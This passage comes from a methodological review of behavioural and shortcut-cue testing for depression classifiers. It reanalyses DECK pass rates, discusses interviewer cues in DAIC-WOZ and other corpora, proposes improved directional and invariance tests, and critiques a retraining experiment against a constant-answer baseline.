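Sentiment models have failed similar tests far less often. When Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are brilliant" to tweets about airlines, BERT's sentiment score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1 in only 0.2% of cases. Microsoft's service had the highest failure rate, at 12.6%, while most DECK failure rates are between 20% and 40%. Training labels may explain much of the difference. TWSELFDIAG labels the person rather than the tweet, so training on it does less to teach a model how people describe symptoms.

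### BERT's reaction to denials

A model that recognises symptoms should pass both tests in each pair. BERT trained on TWSELFDIAG mostly passes the statements and fails the denials:

| PHQ-9 item | Symptom stated | Symptom denied |
|---|---|---|
| Interest or pleasure | 65.91% | 36.23% |
| Low mood | 87.96% | 61.31% |
| Tiredness | 80.98% | 37.48% |
| Appetite | 77.87% | 35.46% |
| Feeling like a failure | 88.37% | 39.90% |
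| Concentration | 86.83% | 50.36% |
| Slowness or restlessness | 77.34% | 62.84% |
| Death or self-harm | 37.24% | 46.61% |

If confidence means P(depressed), adding "I have no problems with my appetite" raised BERT's depression score by more than 0.1 in almost two thirds of tweets. Adding "I love doing all my activities!" had nearly the same effect even though it contains no negation, so missing the word "no" could explain only the first result. BERT may give a higher score to any tweet that ends with a first-person remark about the writer's feelings or habits. If so, its 88.37% on statements of failure is poor evidence that it recognises that symptom.

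This table means much less under the other reading of confidence. A denial that correctly lowered a non-depressed tweet's score from 0.30 to 0.10 would count as a failure, and such correct responses could in principle explain all the failed denials.

Novikova and Shkaruta write that BERT does better on tests for the absence of symptoms, and ALBERT and RoBERTa on tests for their presence, but their appendix shows the opposite. Across its two training sets, BERT averages 73.6% on statements of a symptom and 58.9% on denials, while ALBERT and RoBERTa each do about one point better on denials. The NoOverfitting Lab post is consistent with the appendix, since it ranks BERT first on statements.

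### The interview model and the missing correlation

RoBERTa trained on DAIC-WOZ has the highest average pass rate of the seven models on the directional tests, 79.8%, although it performs close to chance in ordinary testing. Its pass rate is over 99.9% on five of the eight denial tests (T8, T13, T15, T17 and T19), with one to four failures per test in 6,697 utterances.

The model's results on symptom statements suggest that it reacts more to the extra text than to the symptom. Eight of the nine pass rates are between 77.65% and 78.14%, although the sentences range from "I have insomnia" to "I want to kill myself". This would happen if almost any added sentence lowered the scores of the same 1,480 or so utterances and did not change the others. The model would then fail about 22% of the statement cases and almost none of the denials. The denial tests T10 and T23 do not fit this explanation.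 The model passes only 81.65% and 66.84% of their cases, so some added sentences do raise its score.

The model's reported pass rate on T21 is even stranger, at 0.97%. This would mean that adding "People say I keep a good pace" raised its confidence by more than 0.1 in 99% of utterances. The other six models pass between 62.84% and 73.68% of the same test. The figure may be a proportion mislabelled as a percentage, in which case the pass rate is 97%, or a misprint for something like 99.97%.

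The DAIC-WOZ result for T21 affects RoBERTa's somatic average. Novikova and Shkaruta report that RoBERTa does best on cognitive symptoms, with 75.67% against 72.23% for somatic ones. Without the T21 result, the somatic average is 75.8% and the difference disappears. If the true value for T21 is 97%, RoBERTa does best on somatic symptoms, like the other two models.

The interview model also accounts for the correlation of only 1.6% that Novikova and Shkaruta found between the directional tests and ordinary metrics. They argue that relying on ordinary metrics alone can hide important weaknesses, and a correlation near zero seems to support them. Correlating each model's accuracy with its average over the 17 tests gives the same figure, 0.016.

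With seven models, however, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.016 runs from about −0.75 to 0.76, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. Leaving out the interview model, which performs near chance, raises the correlation to 0.65. Six models are too few to show that this relationship is real, but a near-zero correlation that depends on one such classifier is weak evidence that directional tests measure something different from accuracy.

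### Pass rates that follow the number of wordings

The results for models trained on TWPHMDEPR depend on how many wordings a test has, and hardly at all on whether its sentences state or deny a symptom. The paper doesn't mention this pattern.

| Wordings | Tests | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T7, T8, T10, T13, T15, T17, T18, T21 | 68.4–75.4% | 71.9–73.7% | 71.9% |
| 2 | T12, T22 | 73.7%, 78.9% | 71.9%, 77.2% | 70.2%, 77.2% |
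| 3 | T9, T16, T19, T23 | 59.6–64.9% | 64.9% | 59.6–61.4% |
| 4 | T11, T20 | 80.7%, 78.9% | 77.2%, 77.2% | 77.2%, 75.4% |
| 5 | T14 | 64.9% | 64.9% | 61.4% |

RoBERTa passes 41 of 57 cases on each of the eight tests that use a single wording. Two of these tests state a symptom and six deny one. RoBERTa's confidence therefore falls too far on 16 tweets after each statement and rises too far on 16 tweets after each denial. The meaning of the sentences is very unlikely to produce such a regular result.

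One possible cause is a programming error that compared the output for a tweet with the output for a different tweet's edited version. Suppose a model's outputs are all close to 0 or 1 and the added sentence doesn't change them. If the outputs for the edited tweets are in the wrong order, some tweets will seem to go from 1 to 0 and exactly as many will seem to go from 0 to 1. Statements and denials would then have the same failure rate, and using a different number of wordings could change the order, and therefore the rate. Nothing in the paper confirms this. The pattern does not appear in the two larger datasets, but if there was an error, the same code probably produced those results too.

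The TWPHMDEPR figures shouldn't count as evidence about symptoms until someone explains the pattern. They make up half of the published averages for BERT and ALBERT and a third of those for RoBERTa.

### The check on text length

Adding a sentence also makes a text longer, and the extra length alone might change a classifier's prediction. Novikova and Shkaruta compared failed and passed cases on the number of words, the number of different words, the number of characters and average word length. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the texts on a measure and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. None of the differences was significant, and they conclude that the added length does not influence the results.

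The check can't support that conclusion. Every case, passed or failed, had a sentence added to it, so the comparison shows only that long texts fail about as often as short ones. If adding any sentence lowered the scores of a fifth of texts, regardless of their length, the check would not detect it. To measure the effect of the addition itself, the tester has to add a sentence unrelated to depression.

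### A specification for a better directional test

The tester should first fix what the score is. Let *p* be the softmax output for "depressed", whichever label the model chooses. For each text *x*, the tester makes three versions by adding a sentence in the same place:

- *xₛ* states a symptom ("I have trouble falling asleep")
- *x_d* denies it ("I have no trouble falling asleep")
- *xₙ* is neutral ("I usually buy bread on Saturdays")

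The neutral version replaces the original text as the baseline, so all the compared texts have about the same length and end with a remark about the writer. A single neutral sentence might contain an accidental cue, so using several and averaging their scores is safer.

| Added sentence | The case passes if |
|---|---|
| States the symptom | *p*(*xₛ*) − *p*(*xₙ*) ≥ 0.1 |
| Denies the symptom | *p*(*xₛ*) − *p*(*x_d*) ≥ 0.1, and *p*(*x_d*) − *p*(*xₙ*) ≤ 0.1 |

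A statement must now raise the score by a minimum amount. A denial must score clearly below the matching statement and must not raise the score much above that of the neutral version. A denial need not lower the score below the baseline, because a depressed person can sleep well.

Three invented texts show how the results would differ from those under DECK's rule, with confidence taken as P(depressed):

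| | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Neutral sentence added | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Symptom stated | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Symptom denied | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| DECK's rule, statement / denial | fail / pass | pass / fail | pass / pass |
| New rule, statement / denial | pass / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |

Adding any sentence to text A lowers the score, but the score still differs depending on whether the sentence states or denies the symptom. Adding any sentence to text B raises the score by almost the same amount, whichever it does. Additions to text C don't change the score. Text C gets the best result under DECK's rule.

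If a test requires the score to rise by at least 0.1, a text whose neutral version already scores 0.95 cannot pass. The tester can leave such texts out and report how many there were. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, allows this because testers can write their own pass rule, and the software does not count a case if the rule returns "None".

For fine-tuned models, whose outputs are often close to 0 or 1, this could remove most of the data. An alternative is to measure movement in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which for a classifier with two labels equals the difference between its raw scores. Log-odds have no upper limit. A rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 is a movement of 0.70 in log-odds, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is a movement of 0.41. In the middle of the scale, a minimum of 0.4 in log-odds would therefore require about the same change as a minimum of 0.1 in probability.

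The value of 0.1 is arbitrary. Testers should set it before they see the results and also report the pass rate at a few other values, such as 0.05 and 0.2.

Sentences that state a symptom are best added to non-depressed texts that do not already mention it, because the scores of those texts have room to rise. The rule in the NoOverfitting Lab post instead added them to depressed texts, many of which may already have had high scores. Leaving out texts that contradict the added sentence would also avoid cases where even a careful reader could not say which way the score should move.

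People who know the questionnaire should write and check the sentences, and the models under test should not be used to choose them. Testers should add each wording to every text and report results separately for each wording. BERT's T22 result has 2,476 cases but only two wordings, so it is strong evidence about those two sentences but weak evidence about suicidal language in general. Testing a dozen wordings on 200 texts would provide much better evidence with about the same number of cases. Testers should also store a text identifier with each output, so that versions of different texts are not compared by mistake.

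For suicidal statements, the results should also include the share of texts that the model labels depressed after each statement is added. A score that rises from 0.05 to 0.20 passes the new rule, but the model still labels the text non-depressed, so a screening program that acts on labels would do nothing. Whether a single added sentence justifies a depressed label, however, is a clinical question.

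## Shortcut cues in depression data and how they are found

A directional test covers only sentences that its writer thought might matter, but a classifier can also depend on something no tester thought of, such as a question that the interviewer asks only some participants. Researchers have found several shortcut cues in depression data, mostly without behavioural tests. They trained models on part of the input, hid particular words or rebalanced the training set. Once someone suspects a cue, behavioural tests can check whether a particular model uses it.

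### Follow-up questions in DAIC-WOZ

Ellie, the animated interviewer in DAIC-WOZ, has a fixed set of 191 prompts, from questions about sleep to "uh huh" and "that's great". She may ask whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. If the participant says yes, she asks further questions, such as how long ago the diagnosis was and whether the participant still goes to therapy.

Anyone reading only Ellie's half of the transcript could therefore tell that the participant had reported a diagnosis. People with a past diagnosis are more likely to be depressed now, so the follow-up questions predict the label, but they are not themselves a sign of depression. A classifier that relied on them would tend to miss depressed people who had never been diagnosed. It would also stop working if an interviewer used a different script.

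Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, measured how much Ellie's prompts reveal. They used two kinds of model. Longformer is a BERT-type network for long documents, and a graph convolutional network (GCN) links interviews to the words they contain and does not use word order. They trained each model on 107 interviews, once with only the participants' words and once with only Ellie's, and evaluated it on 35 others, 12 of them with depressed participants. F1 scores in this section are macro-averages over the classes unless stated otherwise.

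| Model | Text used | F1 | Errors in 35 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | participant | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | interviewer | 0.84 | 5 |
| GCN | participant | 0.85 | 5 |
| GCN | interviewer | 0.88 | 4 |

The paper does not report error counts, but they can be calculated from its F1 scores and class sizes. Labelling everyone non-depressed would give 12 errors and an F1 of 0.40. The interviewer-only models did better than this, so they learned to predict depression without any of the participants' words. The evidence that they are better than the participant-only models is much weaker. The difference is one misclassified interview for the GCN and four for Longformer, and even the Longformer difference is not statistically significant in the most favourable case (p = 0.125).

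The position of the cue supports the explanation. Ellie mostly asks about mental-health history in the second half of the interview. When Burdisso and colleagues trained and tested Longformer on only the second half of her prompts, it scored 0.84, the same as with all of them. With only the first half, it scored 0.60. For the participants' words, the two halves gave 0.73 and 0.67. The GCN assigns a score to each word, and in the interviewer-only version the words linked to depression were concentrated in one stretch of the interview. In one interview, the model based its decision on just four questions. They did not include "Have you been diagnosed with depression", presumably because Ellie also asks it of people who say no.

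These results cast doubt on earlier claims that the interviewer's questions help a model by providing context. Among the text-only models that Burdisso and colleagues list, those using only the participant's words had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.84, and those using both speakers' words had scores of 0.77 to 0.86. At least some of that advantage could come from the cue. Burdisso and colleagues then deliberately exploited the cue by labelling a participant depressed only if both GCNs did. This gave an F1 of 0.90, the highest reported until then for text alone on this dataset.

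### Interviewer cues in three corpora

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison on two more corpora. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with a fully automatic interviewer. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom had a clinician's diagnosis of depression. The table gives F1 on development data, except for ANDROIDS, where F1 is averaged over five folds.

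| Model | Text used | ANDROIDS | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | participant | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Longformer | interviewer | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| GCN | participant | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| GCN | interviewer | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The near-perfect scores on ANDROIDS are surprising, because its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The GCN relied on prompts about family, work and the past week, and the paper doesn't explain why these would differ between participants with and without depression. The interviewers may have known who was a patient, or depressed participants may have needed more prompting.

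The transcription could also be responsible. ANDROIDS has no official transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues treated the gaps between a participant's turns as the interviewer's speech and ran a speech-recognition program on them. They did the same for E-DAIC, and in one of their examples the interviewer says "Thanks for watching!", a phrase that such programs sometimes produce from silence. The interviewer's text may therefore contain traces of the participant's pauses, which tend to be longer in depression. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that transcription errors could affect the comparison.

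They had also chosen each model's configuration by its score on the development data, which biases those scores upward. Results on the official test sets were mixed. On DAIC-WOZ, the participant-only Longformer scored 0.68 and the interviewer-only version 0.53, where labelling everyone non-depressed would score about 0.41. The GCN did slightly better with the interviewer's words (0.62) than with the participant's (0.59). On E-DAIC, Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participant's.

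Watawana and colleagues suggest that Longformer's use of context may partly protect it from the shortcut. But on the development data it did slightly better with Ellie's words, so overfitting to 35 interviews seems more likely. The interviewer-only Longformer scored 0.84 on those interviews in the 2024 paper and 0.73 in the 2026 one, and the later paper doesn't explain the drop. The cue is almost certainly real, but its strength is uncertain.

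Such reversals are common with test sets this small. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 model configurations on E-DAIC, which has 56 test participants. The configuration that ranked first in cross-validation ranked 20th on the official test set, and the one that ranked first on the test set had ranked 41st in cross-validation. When they resampled the test participants, the top test-set configuration kept first place in only 32.3% of the resamples.

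Ishikawa and Duke also gave the full dialogue to a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, and asked it to estimate each participant's PHQ-8 score. Its AUC was 0.825, against 0.647 for a text model trained on the participants' words. They argue that the interviewer shortcut does not exist in this design because the language model was not trained on E-DAIC labels. But even without that training, the model can still infer a diagnosis from a question such as "how long ago were you diagnosed". Running it on the participants' words alone would show how much the interviewer's questions contribute to its AUC.

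### Sensitivity to symptom talk

The interviewer still influences a transcript after their turns are removed, because people talk about what they are asked. Ishikawa and Duke tested how strongly the subject of the conversation affects models. They used a language model to rate stretches of speech in E-DAIC from 0 to 3 for how much the speech concerned depression, then compared a classifier's output on the symptom-heavy and symptom-light parts of the same person's interview.

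Across 275 participants, the text model's output was on average 0.422 higher in the symptom-heavy parts. An audio model's output hardly changed (−0.004). The text result held for all five training seeds.

Both parts come from the same person and carry the same label, so the shift cannot reflect a difference between depressed and non-depressed people. The text model must be responding to what the person is saying at that moment. This may be appropriate, because talk of insomnia or hopelessness is evidence of depression. But the average doesn't show whether the model distinguishes having a symptom from discussing it. "I sleep fine these days" could raise the output almost as much as "I can't sleep". A directional test can separate these two cases by comparing matched statements and denials of a symptom.

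### Self-reports, topics and platforms

In social media data, the cue often comes from how researchers choose the control group. The control users in TWSELFDIAG had never posted the string "depress". Those in RSDD, a large Reddit collection described in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (2017), had never posted in a mental-health forum or used a term related to depression. Unless researchers remove the same material from the diagnosed users' posts, a simple word search could distinguish many diagnosed users from controls.

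Researchers can estimate the effect of such words by masking them at test time. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) did this with a model that sorts posts into four classes. Condition names appeared in 45.4% of the test posts.

| Class | F1, original posts | F1, condition names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.884 | 0.800 |
| Depression | 0.758 | 0.711 |
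| Schizophrenia | 0.764 | 0.537 |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| Average | 0.844 | 0.753 |

The loss for depression is small, so the model doesn't depend mainly on the word itself. However, the figures include posts with nothing to mask, so the loss on the affected posts is probably larger. Reddit vocabulary appeared in 17.7% of posts, but masking it changed the average by only 0.001, which suggests that masking in itself does little harm. Masking doesn't test for cues that are not on the word list, such as writing style.

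*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) calls the difference between the original and the redacted score "lexical dependence". Its argument about anxiety applies equally to depression. Early detection matters most for people who haven't yet named their problem, and a standard benchmark score doesn't show how well a model works for them.

Changing the training data may reduce reliance on shortcut cues. Liu, Biester and Mihalcea (2023), in *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, found that models tend to learn direct discussion of mental health more than subtle signs of depression. When they trained only on posts from before each user's diagnosis, many types of classifier did better on a separate dataset labelled using a survey.

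Shortcuts are harder to define when the label itself comes from the wording of the post. *Depression subtype classification from social media posts* (AlSaad, Alshakhs and Thomas, 2026) used 14,983 tweets that annotators had sorted by content into five subtypes of depression and a non-depressed class. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 0.957, compared with 0.765 for the best language models that saw only one example per class. Annotators may well have put a tweet in the postpartum class because it mentions a new baby, so a model that looks for such words would be using the same evidence they did. AlSaad and colleagues accept that the high scores may reflect wording specific to the dataset. The scores do not show that the model can tell which subtype a person has.

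Topics and writing habits also differ between platforms. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained depression classifiers on data from several platforms and found that performance fell substantially when they applied a model to a different platform. They also identified confounding factors that can make researchers overestimate performance. The poor results on outside Chinese interviews show that the transfer problem remains six years later. A drop in performance on new data does not identify the cue, because the new data may also have a different share of depressed people or a different definition of depression.

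### Removing words and shuffling sentences

Tang, Guo and colleagues found in 2024 that MentalBERT depended on topic words as a cue in personal stories from Reddit, while ordinary BERT did not. MentalBERT's extra training on mental-health text may have increased this dependence. Tang (2026) reports in a doctoral dissertation, *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being*, that simpler classifiers such as naive Bayes and logistic regression also depended heavily on explicit mental-health terms.

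Tang also shuffled the order of the sentences. BERT and MentalBERT both withstood this, which Tang considers a critical capability for analysing long narratives. But keeping accuracy after shuffling shows only that a classifier doesn't depend on the order of events or on a cue in a fixed position, such as an opening sentence that names the condition. It may still be counting keywords, since a program that only counts words gives the same output whatever order the sentences are in.

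For example, the GCN trained on Ellie's prompts ignores word order, so it would pass a shuffling test perfectly even though it classifies people by the follow-up questions.

The dissertation's summary gives a p-value below 0.05 for resilience to shuffling, which is hard to interpret because a value that low normally means that something changed. To show that accuracy stayed the same, a tester would have to choose the largest acceptable drop in advance, say two percentage points, and show that the confidence interval for the change excludes any larger drop.

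### Gender and speaker identity

DAIC-WOZ has a gender imbalance as well. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, counted the training interviews:

| | Depressed | Non-depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17 | 27 | 39% |
| Men | 14 | 49 | 22% |

A model can therefore gain a little by working out the speaker's gender. A rule that labelled every woman depressed and every man non-depressed would score only 0.51 on the 35 validation interviews.

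Bailey and Plumbley rebuilt DepAudioNet, a model that uses the pitch and other frequencies of the voice, and retrained it on 14 interviews from each of four groups: depressed women, non-depressed women, depressed men and non-depressed men. Its F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.539 in one set-up and from 0.634 to 0.549 in another. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the main reason, since gender balancing only reduced it from 62 interviews to 56, and the original method already balanced the two classes. The F1 of a model that used the raw sound wave changed less, with results ranging from a drop of 0.031 to a gain of 0.022.

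These differences are suggestive at best, because the validation set has only seven depressed women and five depressed men. The study also didn't test text models. Those could infer gender from phrases such as "my husband", which DECK's tests T1 and T2 leave in place.

The speaker's identity can also be a cue if recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) measures this in speech models by varying how many speakers the two sets share while keeping the training set the same size. Its results indicate that three model architectures all rely on speaker identity. Text classifiers face the same risk if researchers split interviews into utterances and then assign the utterances to the two sets at random. According to a review that Ishikawa and Duke cite, at least 6 of 66 depression studies had the same participants in both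 sets, and another 16 gave too little detail to tell.

### What each method can detect

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out that held-out data contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Researchers therefore need other methods to find these cues, and they use each one to answer a different question.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on outside data | The model depends on something specific to its source | Which feature is responsible, and cues that both sources share |
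| Input ablation (training on part of the input) | That part contains information about the label | Whether a model trained on the full input uses it |
| Masking words at test time | The model's score depends on those words | Cues that are not on the list |
| Automated cue discovery | A pattern predicts the label and changes the model's output | Topic, style and other patterns that are hard to write as a rule |
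| Behavioural test | The model reacts to a particular edit | Cues that nobody suspected |

Input ablation takes little effort and needs only a rough idea of where the cue might be. Burdisso and colleagues suspected Ellie's prompts as a whole and found the important questions afterwards. But the method mainly tests the data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a study of fake-news detection, says that when similar experiments succeed, "the benchmark, not the model, deserves scrutiny". A score of 0.88 from an interviewer-only model proves that the shortcut is available, but not that a model trained on both speakers' words uses it.

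Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, turned this kind of ablation into a measurement. They trained one model on the full text and a control model on suspected cues only, such as the share of punctuation marks. They then compared the two models' losses, where the loss is the average of −ln(*q*) and *q* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

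information beyond the cues ≈ loss(cues only) − loss(full text)

With two equally common labels, guessing gives a loss of 0.693. If the interviewer's words alone gave a loss of 0.45 and the full transcript gave 0.40, the participant's words would lower the loss by only another 0.05. But the derivation assumes that the cues are independent of the rest of the text, and Ellie's follow-up questions depend on the participant's answers, so the result would be only a rough guide for interviews.

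Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for cues in four steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The software keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the training data and again in another part.
3. It checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often for texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.
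4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of a text without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the edit. The software then measures how far the classifier's output for the label falls.

The last step is an invariance test that uses the score instead of the label. This test is useful because a model may not depend on a cue, even one that strongly predicts the label in the data. In a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the software found ten patterns that predicted the label, but BERT relied on only nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten, yet neither model used it. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

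Ravuru and Srivastava did not test their method on depression data. It should be able to express Ellie's questions as code, because her prompts come from a fixed list. Finding those questions would be harder, since the researchers sampled 5,000 training texts per task and DAIC-WOZ has only 107 training interviews. The method would also miss a cue such as a generally more personal writing style. When an edit removes several patterns together, the method cannot measure each pattern's effect separately.

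DECK's tests could not have found the interviewer cue, and adding more tests of the same kind would not have helped. The tests replace pronouns or add a sentence about a symptom, and none of them removes or changes an interviewer's question. Swapping "he" and "she" does not change "how long ago were you diagnosed", so a model that relied entirely on this question would pass T1 and T2. Novikova and Shkaruta also classified utterances one at a time, so no input contained a whole series of follow-up questions.

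### From a suspected cue to an invariance test

Suppose a tester has a classifier trained on both speakers' words in DAIC-WOZ and suspects that it relies on the follow-up questions. The tester could build an invariance test as follows.

1. **Define the cue.** List the questions that Ellie asks only after someone reports a diagnosis, and write code that finds them. Count how often they occur in depressed and non-depressed interviews. If there is no difference, they cannot be a useful cue.
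2. **Choose an edit that keeps the evidence.** Replace each follow-up question with a neutral prompt from Ellie's own stock, such as "could you tell me more about that?" Leave the question about diagnosis and all the participant's answers in place. The reader can still see that the participant said "yes", so the edit removes no information about their history.
3. **Make a control edit.** In another copy of the interview, replace the same number of unrelated questions with the same prompt. This measures the effect of the prompt itself and of disturbing the conversation.
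4. **Check the texts.** Run the code again to confirm that the follow-up questions have gone. Then have a person check a sample, as with any invariance test. An answer such as "about ten years old" may no longer make sense after the new prompt, and the tester should leave out interviews where this changes the meaning.
5. **Run the model on every version.** Use cross-validation, so that each interview goes to a model that did not train on it. Include only interviews that contain at least one follow-up question, and report how many there are.
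6. **Compare the outputs.** Let *t* be the edit that replaces the follow-up questions, *h* the control edit and *p* the output for "depressed". The average effect over *m* interviews is:

(1/*m*) Σ [*p*(*t*(*xᵢ*)) − *p*(*h*(*xᵢ*))]

A clearly negative effect means the follow-up questions were raising the model's output. For example, a model might give an interview 0.91 in its original form, 0.88 after the control edit and 0.38 after the edit under test. The effect is 0.38 − 0.88 = −0.50, and the label changes from depressed to non-depressed although the participant's words are the same.

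If the output doesn't change, the model may still depend on the reported diagnosis, because the participant's answers mention therapists and past treatment. Deleting the whole exchange would show this, but it wouldn't be an invariance test, because it removes something a clinician would want to know. The reverse edit, adding "how long ago were you diagnosed" to the interview of someone who had just said "no", would create a contradiction, so no particular output would be correct.

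## Adding test sentences to the training data

A tester who finds a weakness can try to fix it by training the model on examples of the behaviour it lacks. Novikova and Shkaruta did this with their directional tests and report that F1 on outside data rose in all 14 comparisons, by up to 53.93 percentage points. However, 10 of the 14 final scores are no higher than that of a program that labels every text depressed.

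### The retraining experiment

For each model, Novikova and Shkaruta picked the directional tests whose pass rate was below that model's average. They added the sentences from those tests to the existing training texts and to the development texts, which guide the choice of training settings. This made the texts longer without changing how many there were. They then fine-tuned the model again and tested it on the other datasets.

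The table gives F1 in per cent. The last column is calculated from the class sizes and does not appear in their paper.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Before | After | Always "depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWPHMDEPR | TWSELFDIAG | ALBERT | 52.63 | 68.09 | 68.96 |
| TWPHMDEPR | TWSELFDIAG | BERT | 18.82 | 51.83 | 68.96 |
| TWPHMDEPR | TWSELFDIAG | RoBERTa | 44.54 | 68.96 | 68.96 |
| DAIC-WOZ | TWSELFDIAG | RoBERTa | 11.80 | 65.73 | 68.96 |
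| TWPHMDEPR | DAIC-WOZ | ALBERT | 33.81 | 41.53 | 45.89 |
| TWPHMDEPR | DAIC-WOZ | BERT | 14.21 | 41.13 | 45.89 |
| TWPHMDEPR | DAIC-WOZ | RoBERTa | 24.04 | 45.89 | 45.89 |
| TWSELFDIAG | DAIC-WOZ | ALBERT | 36.61 | 42.66 | 45.89 |
| TWSELFDIAG | DAIC-WOZ | BERT | 39.29 | 41.35 | 45.89 |
| TWSELFDIAG | DAIC-WOZ | RoBERTa | 37.50 | 38.79 | 45.89 |
| TWSELFDIAG | TWPHMDEPR | ALBERT | 69.05 | 70.18 | 67.44 |
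| TWSELFDIAG | TWPHMDEPR | BERT | 70.89 | 72.73 | 67.44 |
| TWSELFDIAG | TWPHMDEPR | RoBERTa | 70.73 | 80.00 | 67.44 |
| DAIC-WOZ | TWPHMDEPR | RoBERTa | 65.06 | 73.68 | 67.44 |

Novikova and Shkaruta suggest that the original models generalised badly because they missed important symptoms, and that the added sentences supplied the missing information.

Three of the "before" scores, those for models trained on TWPHMDEPR and tested on the interviews, differ from the paper's main results. If the main results are used instead, BERT's gain falls from 26.9 points to 4.6, and RoBERTa's rises from 21.9 to 32.8.

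### Comparison with always answering "depressed"

Suppose a test set has *P* depressed and *N* non-depressed texts. A program that calls every text depressed gets all *P* depressed texts right and makes *N* errors, so its F1 is:

2*P* / (2*P* + *N*)

A baseline that labels every text as depressed has an F1 score of 68.96% (2,606 / 3,779) on TWSELFDIAG, which has 1,303 depressed and 1,173 non-depressed test tweets. On the interviews, which have 1,994 depressed and 4,703 non-depressed test utterances, it scores 45.89% (3,988 / 8,691). RoBERTa retrained on TWPHMDEPR matches the baseline exactly on both datasets, and the other eight results are below it.

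RoBERTa probably labelled everything depressed, since its F1 scores exactly match those of that constant answer on two datasets, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Equal F1 scores do not prove identical predictions, however. A model that labelled 1,600 of the tweets depressed and was right about 1,001 of them would also score 68.96%, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Either balanced accuracy or specificity, which is zero for the constant answer, would show whether RoBERTa labelled everything depressed, but Novikova and Shkaruta report neither for the retrained models.

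The largest gain, RoBERTa's rise of 53.93 points in F1 on TWSELFDIAG, is no more convincing, because it could come entirely from labelling more tweets as depressed. If a program labels a random share *q* of texts as depressed, its precision is about π, the share of texts that really are depressed, and its recall is about *q*. Its F1 is therefore about 2π*q* / (π + *q*), which rises with *q*. On TWSELFDIAG, random labelling scores 11.80% when *q* is 7% and 65.73% when *q* is 88%. The retrained model may have some real skill at telling depressed tweets from the rest, but F1 is not enough to establish that.

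### Real gains on 57 tweets

The four results on TWPHMDEPR are better evidence. Its test set has only 29 depressed and 28 other tweets, so few combinations of right and wrong labels can produce each published F1. All eight scores fit a set of this size, and the possible combinations are these:

| Model and original training data | Labelled depressed before | Correct before | Labelled depressed after | Correct after |
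|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, TWSELFDIAG | 55 | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| BERT, TWSELFDIAG | 50 | 34 | 26, 37 or 48 | 42, 39 or 36 |
| RoBERTa, TWSELFDIAG | 53 | 33 | 21 to 41 | 43 to 47 |
| RoBERTa, DAIC-WOZ | 54 | 28 | 28 or 47 | 42 or 37 |

Before retraining, all four models labelled nearly every tweet as depressed. Afterwards they did so less often and classified more tweets correctly. ALBERT's F1 rose by barely a point although the model classified nine more tweets correctly, so F1 understates its improvement.

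ALBERT classified 40 of the 57 tweets correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 57% and 80%. A model could also improve by relying on the word "depression", the likely shortcut in this dataset.

### What the sentences could have taught the models

Novikova and Shkaruta do not say which texts received which sentences. If every text received the same ones, the sentences carried no information about the label and gave the models no basis for associating them with depression. If depressed texts received the statements and non-depressed texts the denials, the testers introduced a shortcut, because each added sentence revealed the label. A model could then have fitted the training data using only the last sentence of each text, and it would be unsurprising if it gave the same answer for every outside text that lacked such a sentence.

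The selection of sentences is also questionable. According to the pass rates in the paper's appendix, BERT trained on TWSELFDIAG fell below its average on eight tests, seven of which use sentences that deny a symptom. All three models trained on TWPHMDEPR fell below their averages on the five tests with three or five wordings, and on no others except T13 for ALBERT. The pass rates on that dataset vary with the number of wordings, possibly because of a programming error, so the "weakest" tests may not reveal real weaknesses.

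Novikova and Shkaruta do not report a control model retrained with neutral sentences, which would show whether the symptom content mattered. They also do not report repeating the experiment with several seeds, which would help because these models' scores vary widely between training runs. They do not give the retrained models' pass rates on the DECK tests, so it is unknown whether the training corrected the failures it targeted.

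### Gains on tests the model has not seen

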